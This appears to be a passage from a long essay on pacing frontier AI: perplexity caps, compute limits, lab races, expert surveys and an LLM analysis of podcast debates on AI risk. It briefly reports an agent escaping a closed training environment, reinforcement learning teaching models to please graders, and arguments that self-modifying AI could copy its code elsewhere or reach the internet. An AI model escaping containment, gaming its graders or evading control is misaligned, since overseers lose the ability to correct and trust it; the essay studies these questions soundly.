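In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

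loss = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = 2^loss

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. A better model that gives it a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. Pachocki thinks most other AI methods merely harness the intelligence that this training produces, so perplexity should track the source of progress. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

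Altman and Brockman endorsed the measure eight days later, in their proposal for limits on superintelligence. They wanted limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

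Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using loss as a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

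The evidence for his first objection is strong. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference on Pachocki's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed OpenAI to make nearly all the progress of those years.

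Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that anyone can download and estimated that capability rose 52% as fast among those with the same perplexity as among the best models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months, with a margin of error from about 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over neatly to those companies, and a cap would lead them to put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

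Companies could game the cap, because it would reward them for making their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter "Z". The model assigns zero probability to every "Z" in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

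Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning may be the most worrying for safety. A cap could slow the more predictable stage of training and shift effort to reinforcement learning, which is more likely to teach a model to please its graders instead of doing what they want.

Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. If that is true, nobody can say at what perplexity models become dangerous.

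How serious this is depends on the purpose of the limit. Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think companies should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. They can set the cap at today's score without knowing exactly what it means, whereas someone who wants to continue until danger is close needs a much better forecast.

Larsen and colleagues support the cap despite its faults. They think companies may already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher without better pretraining, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that capabilities could jump if the cap ended or a spy stole the methods. They would like to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

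Another approach is to limit the inputs to AI research instead of the outputs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. This avoids interpreting a score, but someone has to decide which work counts as making AI more capable. The definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does, including its safety research. Westover and Sheffield exempt some safety and product work, and would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than let work on capabilities through.

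### Races and broken promises

Altman and Brockman say they want shared rules because a company that respects a limit may lose to one that doesn't. According to Constantin, they say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A developer that is six months ahead of a rival can spend those six months on safety before the rival catches up, even if the rival ignores every limit. A longer pause requires the rival's cooperation and, if the rival is in another country, probably an agreement between governments. Vinge's objection then applies, since each government may expect the others to cheat. Inspectors could reduce that fear, but a perplexity score is harder to check than a missile silo because the score depends on data and software inside the company.

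Companies may also move or abandon a threshold when they reach it, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to stop training. OpenAI calls the future "very unpredictable" in *our principles* and says it must be prepared to update its positions as it learns more. Stephen Downes called OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That seems too harsh, because anyone who doubts their own forecasts should expect to put some thresholds in the wrong place. A company may have good grounds for raising a limit after better tests show that a capability is less dangerous than it feared, but not if the only change is that its next model would exceed the limit. Outsiders can tell these cases apart more easily if the company states beforehand what evidence would justify a change and someone else judges whether it has that evidence. Altman and Brockman's proposal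 includes a version of the first condition but doesn't say who would judge the evidence.

Karpf's reply to Amodei, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is also mainly about who should judge. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

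Rules can favour large companies. A testing programme that costs $10 million takes a tenth of a percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, and half from a start-up that earns $20 million. A limit on the most capable models has a more mixed effect. It holds back the leader first, which lets rivals catch up, but it also stops them from overtaking, which helps whichever company already has the most customers. Governments could exempt developers far below the limit and pay for independent testing, but the largest companies could still influence where the limit is set.

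### Who chooses the direction?

Karpf argues more broadly that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change which direction is profitable. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made a similar argument in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They wrote that the race to build ever larger systems was "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions driven by profit. They wanted people to focus on exploited workers, data taken without permission and concentrated power rather than on "powerful digital minds", which they considered imaginary.

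These critics think that talk of inevitability hides the people making the choices. "AI will replace illustrators" leaves out the company that decides to train a model on illustrators' pictures and the publisher that decides to stop paying for new ones. The founders of Mechanize would answer that a publisher who keeps paying will lose business to one who doesn't. That is often true of a single firm, which is why Karpf looks to regulation that changes the incentives for all firms.

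The critics' priorities also depend on a forecast. If powerful digital minds are imaginary, it makes sense to ignore them and deal with present harms. That forecast looks much weaker now than it did in 2023. Their case for public control doesn't depend on that forecast, because more powerful AI would make it more important who decides how companies use it.

Acemoglu and Johnson apply the argument to work in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They argue that wages tend to rise when technology creates new tasks for people and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains, but that new technology doesn't raise wages automatically. Companies can also use machines just to replace people, sometimes with little improvement in the service, as with self-checkout tills. Acemoglu and Johnson think policy affects which kind of technology companies develop.

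One of their examples is tax. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, and equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 before tax and a machine would do it for $110. After tax the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the company buys the machine, even though it costs more before tax. If both rates were 15%, the worker would cost $115 and the machine $126.50, and the company would keep the worker.

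Legislators could equalise the rates without forecasting anything about AI. Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to fund technology that makes workers more useful, which requires more foresight. A program that helps nurses read scans might let a hospital treat more patients or employ fewer nurses, and officials funding the research may not know which.

The tax change would also matter less if machines became very cheap. A machine with a pre-tax price of $10 would cost less than a worker at any plausible tax rate. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. If he is right, workers and machines will remain close enough in cost in many jobs for policy to decide which are used. But he made that estimate before AI agents could carry out long software jobs, and it now looks low. If machines can do nearly all work cheaply, as Barnett and colleagues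 expect, governments would have to rely more on sharing the income from machines than on influencing which jobs they do.

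## What surveys of researchers and forecasters show

Most people who work on AI never argue about it in public, so the best-known voices may not represent them. Several teams have surveyed much larger groups. None set out to test the reduction claim, but their results give some idea of whether people's beliefs about AI go with the policy views the claim implies.

### Beliefs about control

AI experts who want AGI soon are more confident that people could switch it off. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About 10% of those invited responded, most of them academics. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and chose when, if ever, people should build AGI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

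The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

One of the nine statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations of all the answers, which is large for a survey of opinions. But 3.4 is only a little above neutral, so even those who wanted AGI soon were, on average, not certain that they could turn it off.

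This gives the reduction claim some support on one kind of steering, control of a single system. Field didn't ask whether governments could slow or stop AI development, or how foreseeable AI is. The two clusters differ in what they predict about AI's behaviour. The statements about goals and drives are forecasts, and someone who strongly agrees with either one thinks AI's behaviour is predictable in that respect.

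Field suggests that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with research on AI safety. Only 15% of participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to read about it, so the scepticism may have come first. Field also gave participants a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. Because the reading took only a few minutes, this is only mild evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments.

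Saeri, Graham and colleagues came closer to measuring steerability in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. For the risks they knew best, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and again if both made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the danger.

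| Source of harm | Risk if nothing changes | Risk with mitigation | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Of these five, the experts thought mitigation would reduce the risk from competition by the largest share. Vinge and the founders of Mechanize would have expected the opposite, since they think competition makes AI impossible to stop.

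These risks are far milder than extinction. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and a single very bad cyberattack might cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing system. They note that they can't tell whether a large fall in a risk means that it is easy to reduce or only that it was high to begin with. They report averages across experts, but testing the reduction claim would require checking whether the experts who expected mitigation to work best also most wanted governments to require it.

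### One belief, two opposite attitudes

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, analyses 4,260 replies to a June and July 2024 survey of authors of recent AI papers. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest chose neither.

Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry about AI: about 5% did, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable.

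Barnett and his co-founders think AGI is coming and want to get there sooner, while Vinge thought much the same and was uneasy about it.Given this contrast, a belief that AGI is inevitable doesn't settle a person's attitude toward it. The difference could come from what people value, or from whether they expect AGI to turn out well.

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that "inevitable" covers only one kind of steering, preventing AGI altogether. Two people who think nobody can prevent AGI may still disagree about whether developers can make it safe, and that might explain why one is eager and the other afraid. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask whether developers can make AGI safe, so their result doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that believing AGI is inevitable isn't enough to determine which of the two someone feels.

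The question also doesn't separate beliefs about predictability from beliefs about steerability. One researcher may call AGI inevitable because the technical trends look clear to her, even though she thinks a treaty could interrupt them. Her claim is mainly about predictability. Another may give the same answer but be making a claim mainly about steerability, because he thinks no treaty would hold but has no idea when AGI will arrive.

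The two attitudes may also belong to different people. Only about five in every 100 people who thought AGI inevitable gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Even if all five opposed rapid development, the other 95 could still be keener on it than the sceptics are.

Perhaps people who think AGI is inevitable expect AI to be more powerful, which gives them more to hope for and more to fear. Their other answers fit this explanation. They worried more about privacy than the sceptics did (5% compared with 2%) and much less about hype (2% compared with 10%). O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. If this explanation is right, expecting AI to be more powerful makes people feel more strongly about it but doesn't determine which side they take.

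People with different outlooks can also want the same policy. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public was. Both groups wanted more regulation, though they may have had different rules in mind.

### How forecasts differ

The adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. A version of the study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists worried about AI risk spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median specialist 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its forecast much. The specialists'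 median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Six of the worried specialists lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. This made them more hopeful about how people would respond, so they thought catastrophe less likely. The forecasts of at least these three therefore depended partly on their beliefs about steerability.

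The participants also looked for short-term cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The best one was what METR would find about AI's ability to act on its own, including to avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Some invented numbers help explain why the effect is so small. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%. She would raise that to 35% if a certain event happened by 2030 and lower it to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic who says 1% would move to 3% or 0.5%. If she thinks the event is 60% likely, he thinks it 20% likely and the true chance is 40%, the gap between them will shrink on average from 24 points to

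0.4 × (35 − 3) + 0.6 × (10 − 0.5) = 18.5

Now suppose that they agree about the event's chance, and that their estimates for 2100 are consistent with it. However much the news changes each estimate, the average gap will stay at 24 points as long as the sceptic's estimate remains lower, because each person's current estimate is already an average of what they would think after either result. So a short-term question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how it will turn out. Rosenberg and colleagues found that expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement, most of which concerned what would happen later.

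They identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The last of the four is about steerability by society as a whole. The other three are mostly about what will happen, and none is about how foreseeable it is. Many people in both groups said they had no confident view of such distant events. The two groups had similarly low opinions of long-range predictability, yet their estimates differed by a factor of about 170. This is fairly strong evidence against the predictability half of the reduction claim.

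A defender of the claim might say that the groups disagreed about which methods of prediction work. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried specialists started from the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. If trusting such arguments counts as a belief about predictability, the claim is more plausible, but it then covers almost any difference in how people weigh evidence.

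The gap also shrank a great deal when participants considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. When asked about outcomes such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about the timing and severity of the harms.

Predictability seems to matter more when researchers discuss particular rules. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly direct route from today's coding assistants to automated AI research,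 while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

They also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, and five clearly preferred those to fixed limits. One company researcher gave unpredictability as the reason, arguing that AI might reach a threshold that looks alarming today but turns out not to matter much, and a ban would then have blocked useful progress. Others doubted that anyone could enforce a limit without intolerable surveillance, which is a doubt about steerability.

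This is the most direct support for the reduction claim in any of these studies, because the researchers themselves mentioned both beliefs when explaining their policy preferences. But it comes from only 25 people, and the reasons they gave in interviews may not be the ones that first persuaded them. Their workplaces may also have influenced both their beliefs and their preferences. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while a doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked looking like cranks. Uncertainty about the path also doesn't always make people prefer transparency to firm limits. Bengio is uncertain too, but he wants governments to be ready to order pauses.

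Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the American public shows more clearly where two groups start to disagree. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the company asked 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

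But the two groups reasoned about jobs in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. When the researchers entered each person's answers into a single economic model, median US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

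So the two groups seem to agree about what very capable AI would do to employment but disagree about how capable AI will be. The reduction claim might lead you to expect a difference in forecasts, but this one is not about how predictable AI is. The findings are also limited to jobs and growth, and people may reason less alike about extinction. Anthropic's employees may be better informed because they see its models at close range, but they also chose to work there and have an interest in its success.

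### Who answered, and what they were asked

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues think this question is badly framed, because asking it means assuming that AI researchers have special knowledge of the future, and asking for a probability hides how uncertain they are and how varied their concerns are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They instead asked each researcher an open question about the one thing that worried them most, and only 3.4% of the replies concerned existential risk. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

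The first part of the criticism is reasonable, since somebody who designs image classifiers has no obvious expertise in human extinction. But the open question is also biased, because it allows only one main worry. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about criminals using AI, which is already happening. So the two results are compatible, and a low figure on the open question doesn't show that researchers think the risk is low.

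The figure also depends on how the team sorted the replies. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some replies fell into more than one. The largest single category was malicious use, at 10.6%.

Differences in definitions make the surveys harder to compare. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so some respondents who called it inevitable may have been thinking of a good office assistant and others of a superintelligence. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or its population or economy collapsed for at least a million years. An AI takeover that kept billions of people in comfort would not count, though it might count as disempowerment in the AI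 Impacts survey. One reader of the collaboration's summary, who broadly shared the worried group's outlook, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

Selection is at least as serious a problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and could use replies from about 4% of them. Low response rates may distort averages more than they distort the links between beliefs, which the reduction claim is about, but they could distort those links too. If people with mixed opinions were less likely to reply to Field's survey, the two clusters would look more distinct than they are. Field's sample also included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

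Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose people who disagreed, which was a sensible way to study a disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried specialists. The gap between 20% and 0.12% is therefore weak evidence of how far apart AI researchers generally are.

A survey of 59 prominent people in AI safety, taken in February 2026 before a summit on existential risk, had an even narrower sample. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. People who think the danger is negligible rarely attend such summits, so this figure doesn't represent expert opinion in general. Even within this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date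 accounted for about 6% of the variation.

The date was more closely related to what they wanted to do. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. That is a belief about when AI will arrive, which is different from a belief about how foreseeable or steerable it is. (How good experts are at predicting such dates is a separate matter.)

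Several of these surveys are also old for this field. The adversarial collaboration began weeks after the release of GPT-4, and the University College London survey predates the agents that now carry out long software jobs. The share of respondents holding each belief has probably changed since, although which beliefs tend to be held together may have changed less.

### A survey that could test the claim

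None of these studies asked the same people, in separate questions, how foreseeable AI is, how much anyone can steer it and which policies they want. The 25 interviews touched on all three but included too few people to measure how closely the answers were related. A survey to test the reduction claim would not be especially hard to run.

A good survey on predictability would ask separately about AI's capabilities, the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society. It would also separate what people expect from how sure they are, because a single probability can't show both. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die known only to have stars on between one and four of its sides. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. In the same way, one respondent might put the chance of catastrophe between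 30% and 35%, and another between 5% and 60%. Both ranges have a midpoint of 32.5%, but the second respondent thinks the outcome is much harder to foresee.

Researchers asking about steerability would specify who is steering and what they are steering. Respondents could estimate the risk with and without a particular measure, as Saeri and colleagues' experts did, but the measure would be described in detail. For example, the United States and China might agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model, and let inspectors check that they comply. It would be best to ask how likely governments are to adopt and enforce the limit, and then how much it would reduce the risk if they did. Yudkowsky might answer that governments are unlikely to do so, but that the limit would greatly reduce the risk if they did. The founders of Mechanize would also answer that governments are unlikely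 to do so, and probably that the limit would reduce the risk only slightly.

The survey would also need to measure the factors that might matter instead, beginning with whether people expect AI to turn out well or badly. To measure their values, it should include questions that require trade-offs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% feared that it would lead to job losses. Many people must have said both, but the answers don't show whether they would accept job losses in exchange for cures. A better question would be whether they would accept a year's delay in new cures to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Other questions could cover how much they care about future generations, whether it would matter if AI replaced humanity, and how far they trust AI companies,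 their own government and rival governments.

Finally, people would say how strongly they support or oppose specific policies, such as a ban on superintelligence, licensing, transparency rules or subsidies for faster development. A random half should answer these questions first. If their answers about steerability differed from the other half's, that would suggest some people adjust their beliefs to fit the policy they have just supported.

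The researchers could then calculate how much of the variation in policy preferences each set of answers accounts for. Suppose the two beliefs alone account for 40%, the other measures alone for 30%, and everything together for 50%. Then 20 points would be unique to the two beliefs, 10 would be unique to the other measures, and the remaining 20 could be attributed to either. The reduction claim would be false, although the two beliefs would predict policy preferences better than the other measures do. If the two beliefs accounted for 70% and everything else added only a point or two, the claim would be close to right. No set of answers is likely to reach 100%, because people answer the same question a little differently from one week to the next.

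The calculation should allow the effect of each belief to depend on the other. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous has a reason to support a ban only if she also thinks a ban would help. If the researchers just added the effects of the two beliefs, they could miss this and underestimate how much the beliefs explain.

If all the questions together explained 40% of the variation, the survey would need about 300 complete replies to have an 80% chance of detecting two extra measures that together contributed two of those 40 percentage points. At Field's response rate, that means inviting about 3,000 people. Including enough committed accelerationists and safety advocates would matter more than the number of replies, since a sample of moderate researchers might not contain the disagreement that the claim is meant to explain. The two camps should also agree on the wording beforehand, since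 *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast arguments about AI risk, lists definitions among the things people disagree about.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the beliefs cause the preferences. Surveys could test this more directly by asking people to answer the policy questions again under different assumptions. An accelerationist who opposes a treaty against superintelligence could assume that every country would obey it. If she then supported the treaty, steerability was a crux for her. If she still opposed it, she could also assume that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If that changed her mind, she had been relying on a forecast of a good outcome. If it didn't, she must disagree with safety advocates about what is worth protecting.

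## What public debates show

People who argue in public give reasons for their views, and surveys rarely record those reasons in detail. If the reduction claim is right, opponents should disagree mostly about what anyone can foresee or control. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong collected such reasons on a large scale for *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026). They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026.

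### How the podcast study works

The models summarised each guest's views on AI, then broke them down into conclusions and the premises that supported them. Koçak and colleagues distinguish five types of premise:

- Factual premises describe the present or past. Yampolskiy says that no method of checking software gives complete certainty.
- Forecasts describe the future. Sam Altman says that AI will make many jobs go away.
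- Causal premises say what leads to what. LeCun says that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does.
- Definitional premises say what counts as something. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says that true connection means being deeply seen and understood.
- Evaluative premises say what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman says that he prefers real human interaction.

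Speakers often leave premises unstated, so the models also added any that an argument needed to make sense. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one added premise. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

On existential risk, the guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. These make 9,182 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, excluding pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of these pairs (82%), the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.

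The models then looked for conflicting premises. They labeled a disagreement a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other disagreements. More common types of premise would turn up in more disagreements by chance, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of root disagreements with its share of all premises.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of roots | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises |
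|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| Definitional | about 4% | about 6% | under 1% | about 3% |

On existential risk, speakers disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as chance would predict, and about values less often. The thousands of pairs of conclusions all come from the same 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. After Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, the excess of causal disagreements was still between 6 and 17 percentage points.

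### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. In a separate interview, Yampolskiy said that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven conflicts between the two men's arguments and classed three of them as root conflicts.

One root is a forecast. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people. According to the models, four other conflicts follow from this one:

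- LeCun thinks developers can add safeguards as they go, starting with a system about as smart as a cat. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more.
- LeCun thinks engineers can build in rules such as "obey humans". Yampolskiy thinks no check can prove that a system which changes itself will keep to them.
- LeCun thinks that making AI better also makes it more controllable. Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, which would make any guarantee about it worthless.
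- LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades of refinement. Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

Another root is causal. LeCun says that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy answers that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The last root, which the models classed as factual, is about history. LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy gives the same answer as before.

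Nearly all of this debate is about control, and both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so the example fits the steerability half of the reduction claim well. It fits the predictability half badly because, although their forecasts differ, neither man's argument includes a premise about how predictable AI is.

The example also raises doubts about the method. AI could develop gradually and still end up modifying itself, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other. The other two roots both rely on Yampolskiy's premise about second chances, so they may be one disagreement. Even the two conclusions, read literally, are compatible. Nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash, but airlines manage the danger well enough for people to fly. The same reasoning applies to AI only if people could survive its failures, and that is probably the question LeCun and Yampolskiy most need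 to settle. If the models labeled many other compatible conclusions as contradictory, the true rate of conflict is below 82%.

### Design or emergence

Koçak and colleagues also grouped each side's arguments by causal story. Among the pessimists, 12 speakers said that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Others said that technology was outpacing human oversight. Among the optimists, 10 speakers saw no credible near-term route to superintelligence. Others said that AI will lack the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it, whereas animals evolved.

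Koçak and colleagues call the underlying tension "Design versus Emergence". On the design view, AI is a product whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour. On the emergence view, it is a process whose abilities and failures people cannot foresee.

This is very close to the reduction claim, but it is an interpretation of the data. The researchers matched the two sides' arguments by hand, using their own understanding of the debate. The most common optimistic argument they found, that superintelligence isn't close, also has little to do with design. The axis links foresight to control, though people can separate them. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that capabilities emerge in ways nobody understands, but he is still confident about the outcome.

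In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman didn't expect robots to take all the jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected AI to displace few workers for five years and then many more. Much of that disagreement will resolve as the outcomes become known. Some pairs disagreed about values. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for emergency action to help those it harms.

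In the debate about AI companions, Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with her company's chatbot made users feel better. Huberman objected to replacing human contact with AI even if the chatbots made people feel better. Values accounted for about a third of the disagreements about companions but about a quarter of the premises, a difference that could be chance in such a small sample. Definitions also came up somewhat more often than expected, because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship.

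So the method can detect conflicts over values, which makes the low figure for existential risk more credible. But people naturally answer "Could AI kill everyone?" with forecasts and causes, whereas "Should we welcome AI companions?" calls for a judgement. If Fridman's guests had argued about whether to accept a 5% risk of extinction in exchange for faster cures, values would probably have come up more often. The 11% figure is therefore better evidence about disputes over the size of the risk than about disputes over policy.

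### How much of this concerns foresight or control?

Causal premises and forecasts together make up about 66% of the root disagreements on existential risk. This figure doesn't measure the share that the reduction claim explains, because the five types of premise don't correspond to beliefs about predictability and steerability.

LeCun's premise about AI assistants is causal and concerns control. Yudkowsky's premise that an AI able to find security flaws could get itself onto the internet is also causal, but it is mainly about what AI can do. Two people with opposite forecasts may think the future is equally predictable. The models classed LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about built-in rules as factual, though it is clearly about control.

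Suppose that half of the causal roots and a quarter of all the others really concern foresight or control. The total would then be

0.5 × 40.1 + 0.25 × 59.9 = 35%

With 80% of the causal roots and half of the others, the figure would be 62%. Nobody has sorted the disagreements this way, but it is possible because Koçak and colleagues have released their results for every pair.

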